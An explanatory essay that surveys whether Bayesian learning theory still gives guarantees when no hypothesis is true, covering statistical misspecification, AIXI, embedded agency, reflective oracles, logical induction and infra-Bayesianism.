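# Does non-realizability undermine Bayesian foundations for understanding advanced AI agents?

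## What does Bayesian learning still guarantee when every hypothesis is false?

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts probability among them as evidence comes in. The standard theorems supporting this method assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who work on the mathematical foundations of AI, argue that an agent smaller than the world around it cannot rely on that assumption, and they treat this as a central obstacle to a theory of advanced AI agents. Many statisticians and machine-learning researchers are less worried, because they have used false models for decades and those models often predict well.

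### Terms, and what a true hypothesis buys

A Bayesian learner has a *hypothesis class*, the set of possible worlds (or rules for predicting them) that it can consider, and a *prior*, the probabilities it gives those hypotheses before seeing data. *Bayes' rule* multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its *likelihood*, the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed data, then rescales the results to sum to one. These new probabilities are the *posterior*. The learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, and this average is called the *Bayesian mixture*.

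*Realizability* is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true world and, if the class is countable (can be listed), that the prior gives the true world positive probability. Such a prior has a "grain of truth". Non-realizability, which statisticians and economists usually call misspecification, is the failure of this assumption.

*Log loss*, the usual penalty for probabilistic predictions, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits: a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of two.

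An agent that acts as well as predicts also has a *policy*, a rule that gives its action after each possible history. *Regret* is how much worse a learner does than the best member of a stated comparison set, which may contain predictors or policies. Low regret is sometimes impossible because of *traps*, actions with irreversible bad consequences. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two hypotheses. Under one, choosing X as the first move leads to permanent bliss and any other first move leads to permanent misery, while the other hypothesis reverses these outcomes. No policy does well under both, and the agent can't try again. This problem arises even when one of the two hypotheses is true, so it is separate from non-realizability.

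David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that when realizability holds, a Bayesian learner's predictions eventually match the true probabilities of what will happen. Brittany Gelb notes in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that this holds only along the path that the agent's own policy produces. The agent may therefore stay wrong forever about the results of actions it never takes.

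### A guarantee that needs no true hypothesis

One guarantee survives without any of this, and the proof takes a few lines. Write w(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and P_h(x) for the probability that h gives to a whole data sequence x. The mixture gives the sequence the probability

M(x) = sum over all h of w(h) · P_h(x).

No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least w(h) · P_h(x), whichever h one picks. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

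−log M(x) ≤ −log P_h(x) − log w(h).

The probability of a sequence is the product of the successive predictions, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The left side is therefore the total log loss of the mixture, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of h. The mixture's total loss exceeds h's by at most −log w(h). If h has a prior of 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however many observations there are.

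The derivation assumes nothing about where the data came from. In lecture slides, the statistician Peter Grünwald illustrates this with two Dutch television weather forecasters (Grünwald, in *Lucky Ockham*). Someone who knows nothing about weather and starts with a prior of one half on each forecaster will end up at most one bit behind whichever forecaster turns out better, on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

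The bound applies to log loss. For some other losses, such as the number of wrong predictions, Grünwald notes that comparable bounds require a change to the algorithm, which is a subject of the theory of online learning. The bound is also relative to how well the hypotheses predict, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may too.

In Gelb's example of the second limit, a learner watches coin flips and assumes they are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the learner's model is false, but its estimate settles at one half, the best fixed bias for predicting this sequence. Now suppose the flips come in runs of doubling length: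 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads, and so on.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Probability given to heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 22/65 | 64 heads |

The estimate swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and at the end of each run it favors the outcome that is about to stop appearing. More data does not help, because each new run is long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

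The relative guarantee holds throughout. After 31 flips, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of about 30.4 bits, compared with 28.1 for the best fixed bias chosen in hindsight. The guarantee allows a gap of at most log₂(n + 1) bits after n flips, which is 5 bits here. (This limit grows with n, rather than staying fixed, because the prior covers a continuum of biases and no single one has positive weight.) But every fixed bias predicts this sequence poorly. A learner with the doubling pattern in its class would have lost a few bits early on and almost nothing afterwards.

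### What statisticians know about false models

The case statisticians usually study is simpler than these runs. The data come from a fixed source, and the model describes that source wrongly. Statisticians measure the mismatch by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with the model instead of the true distribution. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest divergence from the truth. In 2012 Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart described how the posterior takes the shape of a bell curve centred on the closest model as data accumulate.

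The width of that curve, however, no longer matches how much the estimate would vary if one collected the data again, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field. A 95% interval need not cover even the closest parameter value 95% of the time, and collecting more data generally does not fix this. The closest model can also be an odd choice, because log loss grows without limit as the probability given to an event approaches zero. One outlier that a model treats as nearly impossible can therefore pull the whole fit towards it.

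Jewson also gives a justification for Bayes' rule that doesn't assume a true model. Of all probability distributions over the parameters, the posterior minimises the sum of the expected log loss on the data and the divergence from the prior. Anyone who accepts this as the right trade-off has a reason to use Bayes' rule even when the model is false. Those who care about a different loss can substitute it for log loss, but they then need to calibrate its scale separately.

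The conditions of Berk's result can fail in ordinary-looking problems. The best-known demonstration is *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017). In its simplest experiment, each data point independently has a 50% chance of being exactly (0, 0). Otherwise, x falls anywhere between −1 and 1 and y is random noise around zero. The learner chooses among polynomials of degree 0 to 50. Every hypothesis assumes that the noise is equally strong at every x, and this is the only false assumption. The true curve, the flat line y = 0, belongs to the simplest model in the class, which has a substantial prior.

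With 100 data points, about 50 of them at the origin, standard Bayes still fits a curve with spurious wiggles and predicts badly. The same method did very well when the experimenters trained it without the points at the origin, so those points hurt its predictions even though they lie exactly on the right line.

Grünwald and van Ommen's longer 2014 version of the paper reports larger experiments, in which y depends on four input variables and the learner may use up to 50 or up to 100. When the noise has the same variance of 1/40 throughout, standard Bayes performs very well. They then set half the points to zero and give the rest a noise variance of 1/20, which leaves the average noise variance unchanged. The posterior then favours models with far too many variables, and the predictions have a large squared error and are overconfident. Bayes recovers at very large sample sizes, but it needs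 more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the model is correct, the extra variables make almost no difference.

This result is consistent with the log-loss bound. A mixture of many bad curves can have a narrow spread at x = 0, where half the data lie, and a wide spread elsewhere. This pattern matches the real noise, but no single hypothesis in the class has it. The mixture therefore beats the best single hypothesis in log loss, an effect that Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression, even though the posterior puts its weight on hypotheses that are individually far from the truth. The bound limits how much worse the mixture's log loss can be than that of the best hypothesis. It does not guarantee that the posterior will find the best hypothesis, or that the predictions will be good by another measure.

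Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and at a rate of 0 the learner ignores the data. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a range of rates and keeps the one at which a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior would have best predicted each next point. Because it scores single draws instead of the mixture, it does not reward hypercompression. In the polynomial experiment it picks a rate of about 0.4 and predicts well. In the larger experiments it needs about twice as many points as with a correct model, as expected when half of them carry little information.

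Grünwald and van Ommen admit that the set-up of these experiments was "very 'evilly chosen'", and with finite samples they could not prove that Bayes would stay wrong forever. But Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved such a failure for a related but more artificial classification problem, and the 2017 paper refers to several real data sets on which SafeBayes substantially beat standard Bayes. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that SafeBayes cannot handle some misspecification problems. I take all this as good evidence that the folk version of Berk's theorem, on which Bayes simply finds the nearest model, is unsafe, but as weak evidence about how often it fails in practice.

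Other statisticians would repair a false model by means outside Bayes' rule. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that the most successful Bayesian work proceeds by conjecture and test. The statistician fits a model, looks for ways in which the data contradict it, and replaces it when they do. This checking and revision fall outside the Bayesian theory of confirmation, which only moves probability among hypotheses already under consideration. A plot of Grünwald and van Ommen's data would expose the false assumption at once, since half the points lie in one spot. The view is less complete as a theory of learning. A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of comments on a book about the philosophy of statistics, reports that Gelman himself considers it underdeveloped.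 This gap matters in practice for an AI agent that works alone, because the agent has to check its models and invent new ones itself, and Bayes' rule does not specify how to do either.

### How large should the class be?

If omitting the truth from a hypothesis class causes problems, one response is to enlarge the class. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, proves two theorems relevant to this approach. Both apply to prediction under log loss, for sequences of symbols from a finite alphabet.

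The first result assumes realizability but allows any class, including uncountable ones with no structure. For any rival predictor, Bayesian or not, there is a prior over the class whose mixture has an expected total loss after n observations that exceeds the rival's by at most 8 log₂ n, plus a smaller term of order log log n, whichever member of the class generates the data. At n = 1024 the main term is 80 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per observation. The result holds even when the class is so large that no predictor can bring its average error down to zero, but it does not provide a way to find the prior.

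The second theorem allows the data to come from any source and uses the class only as a set of experts for comparison. Ryabko constructs a class for which every Bayesian mixture of the experts has linear regret, so its average shortfall per observation does not shrink to zero. Another predictor achieves sublinear regret for the same class.

The construction is easier to follow with a number in it. Consider infinite sequences of 0s and 1s in which about 11% of the symbols are 1s. For each such sequence there is one expert. As long as the data agree with its own sequence, the expert gives the next symbol an 11% chance of being 1, which costs it about half a bit per symbol on average. After the first disagreement it predicts the symbol 2 forever. On any one of these sequences, then, only the experts whose sequences match the data so far are of any use, and the matching group keeps shrinking.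 A Bayesian prior has to spread its weight over exponentially many possible beginnings, and on typical sequences this costs roughly another half bit per symbol. The mixture pays about one bit per symbol where the right expert pays half. Yet a predictor that ignores the experts and simply says "11%" every time does as well as the right expert on all of these sequences. (Ryabko's full predictor mixes in two other simple rules to deal with the remaining cases.)

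Ryabko's result is consistent with the bound proved earlier, which applies only to a hypothesis with positive prior weight. Ryabko's class is uncountable, and no prior can give positive weight to more than countably many of its members. For the rest, −log w(h) is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Ryabko points out that the result can hold only for an uncountable class. For a countable class, one can give the k-th hypothesis the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), and the regret against each hypothesis then stays below a constant.

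The second theorem is therefore not a problem for a learner whose hypotheses are computer programs, such as Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, because programs form a countable list. For such a learner, the constants may still be enormous and the hypotheses may all be bad. Ryabko advises making the class large enough to contain the truth, by treating whatever one does not understand as an arbitrary sequence, and accepting that some error will remain. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents that act, also lets hypotheses leave parts of the world unspecified.

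### When predictions guide actions

The results so far assume a learner that only observes. An agent's actions affect which data it sees, so a bound on its prediction error along the path it took doesn't show how well it would have done on another. Theorems about acting well usually guarantee low regret in every environment in the hypothesis class, but Matolcsi shows that this guarantee can mean little outside the class.

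His class contains only bandits, environments in which the probability of each observation depends only on the current action. The agent can play X, which costs 0, or Y, which costs 1, and the observations do not affect the cost, so it should always play X. A different policy starts with Y, keeps playing it as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches to X forever after the first break in the pattern.

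In a bandit environment, the alternating pattern soon breaks. In the worst case, 0 and 1 are equally likely after Y, so the chance that the agent is still playing Y halves every turn. If the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per turn, its regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2). This is about 0.02 for γ = 0.99 and goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so by the usual standard the policy learns the class of bandit environments. But in an environment where the observations do alternate, the agent plays Y forever and its regret is 1.

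A broader class of hypotheses would include the alternating world, but the same problem arises with another pattern. Matolcsi uses a sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any perfect square greater than 1). This sequence is simple to describe but still very improbable under every hypothesis in the larger class he considers.

Matolcsi finds the example somewhat contrived, since nobody would design an algorithm with this particular flaw and it is not obvious why training would select one. But the example does show that low regret inside the class is not enough, by itself, to prove good behaviour outside it. A stricter standard helps in some cases. If the agent follows the single best policy for its prior, knows that its actions do not influence the observations, and has at least one hypothesis that allows every finite sequence of observations, it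 will never choose an action that is worse than another whatever happens. If it gives some credence to hypotheses on which its actions do matter, however, Matolcsi can mislead it again, using a world where Morse code messages keep falsely promising a reward for playing Y. This works only if the agent has a peculiar prior.

The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, consider people who update by Bayes' rule within a model that may be wrong, act on their beliefs, and learn from the results. A strategy and a belief form a Berk-Nash equilibrium when the strategy is optimal given the belief, and the belief puts all its weight on the models nearest the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Berk's nearest model is no longer fixed, because a different strategy can produce different data and so make a different model the nearest.

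One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, and the instructor's comments have no effect. But the instructor ignores regression to the mean and believes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of the praise or criticism. Students praised for good work tend to do worse next time, and those criticised for bad work tend to do better. An instructor who starts out honest, praising everything above average and criticising everything below, will estimate that praise lowers performance by about 0.8 standard deviations and that criticism raises it by as much.

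So the instructor starts to criticise slightly above-average work, even though lying harms their reputation somewhat. This changes which performances get praise, and therefore the estimates. If the harm from a lie is twice the performance's distance from the average, there is an equilibrium in which the instructor criticises everything up to about 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 81% of performances. In that equilibrium, the instructor's belief is the best fit their model allows to the data this behaviour produces.

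Esponda and Pouzo stress that with a false model, an agent's beliefs can be wrong and can depend on its own actions even if it keeps trying every action. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it need not settle. Another of their examples is a monopolist who fits a straight line to a curved demand function. Each new price brings in data from a different part of the curve, which changes the fitted line and therefore the price that looks best. In a special case that Yaw Nyarko analysed in 1991, there is no single price on which the monopolist would settle.

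## Can an agent's hypotheses include a world that contains the agent?

Ryabko's advice was to make the hypothesis class large enough to contain the truth. An embedded agent, which is part of the world it models and acts on, may be unable to do so. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, sees it only through the screen, and is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it, and she then has no true hypothesis for Bayes' rule to favor.

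### An agent smaller than its world

*Embedded World-Models*, a web instalment of the same work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, adds a difficulty unrelated to size. An agent's beliefs can affect the world they describe in a way that makes it impossible for them to be accurate. Suppose someone has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and then build a different route. No map can be right, however much room the mapmaker has.

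Demski and Garrabrant accept that the log-loss bound still holds, but their MIRI essay lists other things that can go wrong without realizability: the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. Estimates of hidden variables and causal structure may also fail. The coin flips in runs of doubling length are an example of oscillation. The list shows that these failures are possible, but not how often they happen.

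The argument from size is also less direct than it looks, because a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis it cannot compute, as a commenter under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* pointed out. Suppose a hidden rule assigns a number to every graph (a set of points with lines between some of them). The number is either always the size of the largest clique, a set of points all joined to one another, or always the size of the largest independent set, a set of points with no lines between them. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number for large graphs. But the learner can find out which rule it is by asking about a graph of n points with every possible line drawn in. The answer will be n if the rule is about cliques and 1 if it is about independent sets.

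In the reply under the post, the respondent accepts the example but calls such cases contrived. In practice, realizability would require a hypothesis class that people can write down, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. The respondent finds this combination extremely implausible. That seems right, but it makes non-realizability depend on a judgement about what is feasible rather than following from the agent's size alone.

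In the clique example, the learner now knows the rule but still cannot say what number the next large graph will get. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same situation on a larger scale, where an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. Bayes' rule is of little help there, because applying it requires the probability each hypothesis gave to the data, which the agent can only approximate.

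### Why AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard model of an agent like Alexei. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and output observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long has prior weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. These weights form the Solomonoff prior, and predicting with it is called Solomonoff induction. At each step AIXI discards the programs that do not reproduce its history. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

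The MIRI essay points out that AIXI's predictions are almost as good as those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is, so AIXI does not have to assume that the world is a program. The known optimality results for its actions, however, assume realizability. One is that AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if its environment is drawn at random from its own prior, which nearly restates Hutter's definition of AIXI. The other is about a variant that uses *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to the posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. This variant's performance approaches the optimum in any environment that behaves like a program with access to random bits. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well when realizability fails.

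Realizability fails if the environment contains AIXI. To weigh its hypotheses exactly, AIXI would have to determine what every program will eventually output. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no program can reliably tell which ones. So AIXI is not computable, and because its hypotheses are all computable, they don't include a world that contains AIXI or a second AIXI to play against. Demski and Garrabrant object that Hutter's definition of intelligence requires an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. They don't object that nobody can run AIXI, since they want to understand agents and don't need a working one.

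### Agents that model each other

Game theorists faced this problem earlier, because each player in a game is part of the other players' world. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever. They showed that if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

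Such priors are hard to find because the class of strategies that players consider possible has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Small classes can meet this condition. One example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the class of all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, the best response has the same form. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*). Adding the missing strategy doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it changes the other player's beliefs and so the other player's best response, which may then be missing too (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal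 Predictive Intelligence*).

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that for many games no class can have four attractive properties at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state them as follows:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
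- For every strategy that randomises, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions the first would take with more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows where the tension comes from. Two players each show a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If both play deterministically and learn to predict each other, whoever is about to lose will switch, and the other player's prediction is then wrong.

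A *reflective oracle* solves this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the true probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

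Letting the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly one half removes the paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

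Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program with such an oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable strategy, as well as the Bayes-optimal strategies for a wide range of priors over the class itself. The class lacks the third property, so Nachbar's theorem does not apply to it. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually takes an action to which Wyeth and colleagues' strategy gives zero probability.

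Wyeth and colleagues also clarify that the 2016 paper was mainly about players who do not know the game, and that it did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2025 paper does prove one, showing that in a known repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable priors over this class end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium.

When the players must also learn the game, a grain of truth is not enough. A Bayes-optimal agent may wrongly believe that some action would be disastrous, never try it, and so never learn otherwise. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling for unknown games, because its randomness makes the agent explore. The result is still only an equilibrium, which may be a bad one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, notes that two such agents may settle on defecting forever in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans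 and colleagues observe that exploration may also disable the agent, which would still count as optimal afterwards because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

This approach requires unlimited computation. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can print guesses that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell when the guesses have become good enough. Every player must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Reflective oracles therefore deal with self-reference but not with the problem of size, and Emmy doesn't have one.

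### Putting the agent's own actions in the model

AIXI's hypotheses predict observations and treat the agent's actions as coming from outside. A more direct way to embed the agent is to treat its actions as data too, and use the Solomonoff prior to predict the whole history of actions and observations together. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) checked that assumption in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

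Their test case is a very simple environment in which each observation copies the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the joint predictor never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of observations falls to zero. The original AIXI avoids this problem because "copy the action" is one of its hypotheses and has a fixed positive weight.

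This is consistent with the log-loss bound, which limits the joint predictor's total loss on actions and observations together. A predictor can do unexpectedly well on the actions and badly on the observations while its total loss stays within the limit.

The failure occurs on an uncomputable sequence of actions, a worst case that an adversary might pick. The agent picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would behave badly in practice. The failure also depends on the fact that the Solomonoff prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one lets the predictor learn every deterministic environment in the class that keeps producing observations, whatever the actions are. Whether anything similar holds for environments with randomness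 is an open problem.

Meulemans and colleagues go further and combine joint prediction with oracles. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a complete universe, including the agent and how it learns. The agent is therefore uncertain about its own policy and treats its choices as evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, deciding to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so cooperation can be the better choice. They prove that a group of such agents comes close to an equilibrium in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of the others.

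Meulemans and colleagues offer two versions. The first uses a reflective oracle, which lets agents have different priors and plan over an infinite horizon, but it arbitrarily assigns the probability of programs that never finish to actual outputs. The second uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agents' shared prediction model and leaves out the unfinished programs, as Solomonoff induction does. This version requires all agents to have the same prior and limits how often they can consult the oracle per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. That number has to keep growing. For a fixed number of steps, they construct a case in which the agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though its prior has a grain of truth.

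Both versions need an uncomputable agent and an oracle that all agents share. Meulemans and colleagues think any practical approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lack the grain of truth. They leave open whether the benefits would then shrink gradually or disappear, so it remains unsettled how much non-realizability matters for real agents.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent that cannot work out all the consequences of its beliefs also needs probabilities for mathematical and computational facts. Ordinary Bayesian theory does not allow for this uncertainty, since it assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The MIRI essay explains that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. Non-realizability therefore also arises in pure mathematics. If an agent starts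 with a computable prior over mathematical statements and updates it on each new proof, the prior contains no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities can swing wildly as proofs come in.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, proposes an answer based on a market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, so its price works as a probability. A separate process keeps publishing new theorems. A trader is any trading strategy that a program can carry out efficiently (in polynomial time). The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this criterion. It simulates more and more traders and each day sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist,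 just as one guarantees that reflective oracles exist.

This condition implies that prices converge and that, in the limit, they form a consistent probability distribution. It also implies that if an efficient program can write out an endless list of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1, even if its proof won't appear until much later. To see why, suppose the price kept dropping below 0.9. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 0.1, and repeat this forever without risking more than the price of one share.

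Logical induction compares its prices with traders, much as the log-loss bound compares a mixture with its hypotheses, so it doesn't need a prior over complete mathematical worlds that contains the truth. But its guarantees hold only in the limit. Prices can be nonsense for any finite number of days, and no general computable bound exists on how long they take to settle, because such a bound would let a program decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It shows that good reasoning about mathematics without logical omniscience is possible in principle, but gives little idea of how well a real agent with an hour to think could do.

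### Hypotheses nobody has thought of yet

Even the logical inductor works through a list of traders that its designers fixed in advance, but people sometimes think of hypotheses they had not considered before. Philosophers of science have long suggested reserving some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something else is true". But this hypothesis gives no definite probability to any observation, so we cannot use Bayes' rule to update its probability.

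The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule for assigning probabilities when a new possibility turns up. The rule moves some probability from the old hypotheses to the new one and keeps the ratios among the old ones fixed. If A had 0.75 and B had 0.25, and a new hypothesis C gets 0.2, then A falls to 0.6 and B to 0.2. The log-loss bound then covers C as well, so the mixture's future loss exceeds C's by at most about 2.3 bits. Adding C raises the mixture's future loss relative to A or B by at most about 0.3 bits. The bound does not cover losses from before anyone thought of C, and the rule does not settle how much probability C should get.

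Critics, including the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, deny that the ratios should always stay the same. Suppose a man sees his wife go into his best friend's house on an evening she said she would be working, and concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone points out that they might be planning his surprise birthday party. The party would explain what he saw, so an affair becomes less likely relative to ordinary friendship, although he had already considered both. One can defend the rule by saying that he is also reconsidering his old evidence, but then the rule describes only part of the change in his beliefs.

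Richard Jeffrey's *radical probabilism* drops the requirement that every rational change of belief be an update on evidence. In Jeffrey's well-known example, someone who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight might raise their probability that it is green from 0.3 to 0.7 without learning any statement for certain. In a 2020 essay, Demski applies the idea to agents with limited computing power, whose beliefs can reasonably change just because they have thought for longer.

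An agent that gives up Bayes' rule may act on Monday in ways that work against its actions on Tuesday, a problem that worried Demski and Garrabrant earlier. The MIRI essay describes Bayesian updating as the main known way to prevent this. Radical probabilism keeps part of that protection by requiring an agent's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. For example, an agent that assigns a claim a probability of 0.5 today but expects to assign it 0.7 tomorrow would sell a bet on it today for 0.5 and expect to buy it back for 0.7. Logical inductors satisfy a version of this condition in the limit. The condition rules out some ways of changing one's mind, but an agent that meets it may still never think of the right hypothesis.

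## Does infra-Bayesianism supply the missing guarantees?

An agent may never think of a complete description of its world, but some of its hypotheses can still describe part of it correctly. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, built a theory of learning on this idea. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the theory as a solution to non-realizability for agents that learn and act.

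### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy gave an example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. No single probability distribution can express this, because a distribution also gives probabilities for the odd bits. The hypothesis can instead be expressed by a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of distributions. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members.) This set contains every distribution on which the even bits are certain to be 0, including those whose odd bits no computer could predict. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is in the set.

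The agent has no probabilities for the members of a credal set, a condition economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, so it can't average over them. Instead it uses *maximin*, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People usually pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn, whichever color they bet on. If people value money linearly, no prior explains this, because under any prior the bets on red and black from the same urn are worth $100 together. But if the probability of red from the second urn can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, maximin values each bet on that urn at $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

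An infra-Bayesian agent considers many credal sets and has an ordinary prior over them. It values a policy at

sum over all h of w(h) · (the policy's lowest expected reward under any distribution in h),

where w(h) is again h's prior probability. If every set has only one member, this is the usual Bayesian average.

The most common objection is that planning for the worst case is paranoid. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, for example, but it would be foolish to choose policies by how well they do in that case. Kosoy replies that, in the formula, the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and a hypothesis can limit the probability of a stroke to a low value. This is a good reply as long as the agent has such hypotheses for most of the things that matter to it.

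Economists used sets of distributions much earlier. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which a person's choices follow maximin over a credal set. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent started from a single approximate model and looked for policies that still work when an imaginary opponent distorts it. The opponent incurs a penalty that rises with the distorted model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original.

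Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci later separated two worries: not knowing which of several models is right, and suspecting that none of them is. Their decision-maker scores an action by the minimum, over all distributions p, of

expected utility under p + λ · (divergence of p from the nearest model).

When λ is very large, the rule becomes maximin over the models alone. A smaller λ gives more weight to distributions outside the set. This approach keeps the models precise and adds a margin for error, while Kosoy and Appel make each hypothesis vague enough to be true. Ryabko's advice to treat whatever one doesn't understand as an arbitrary sequence is closer to their approach.

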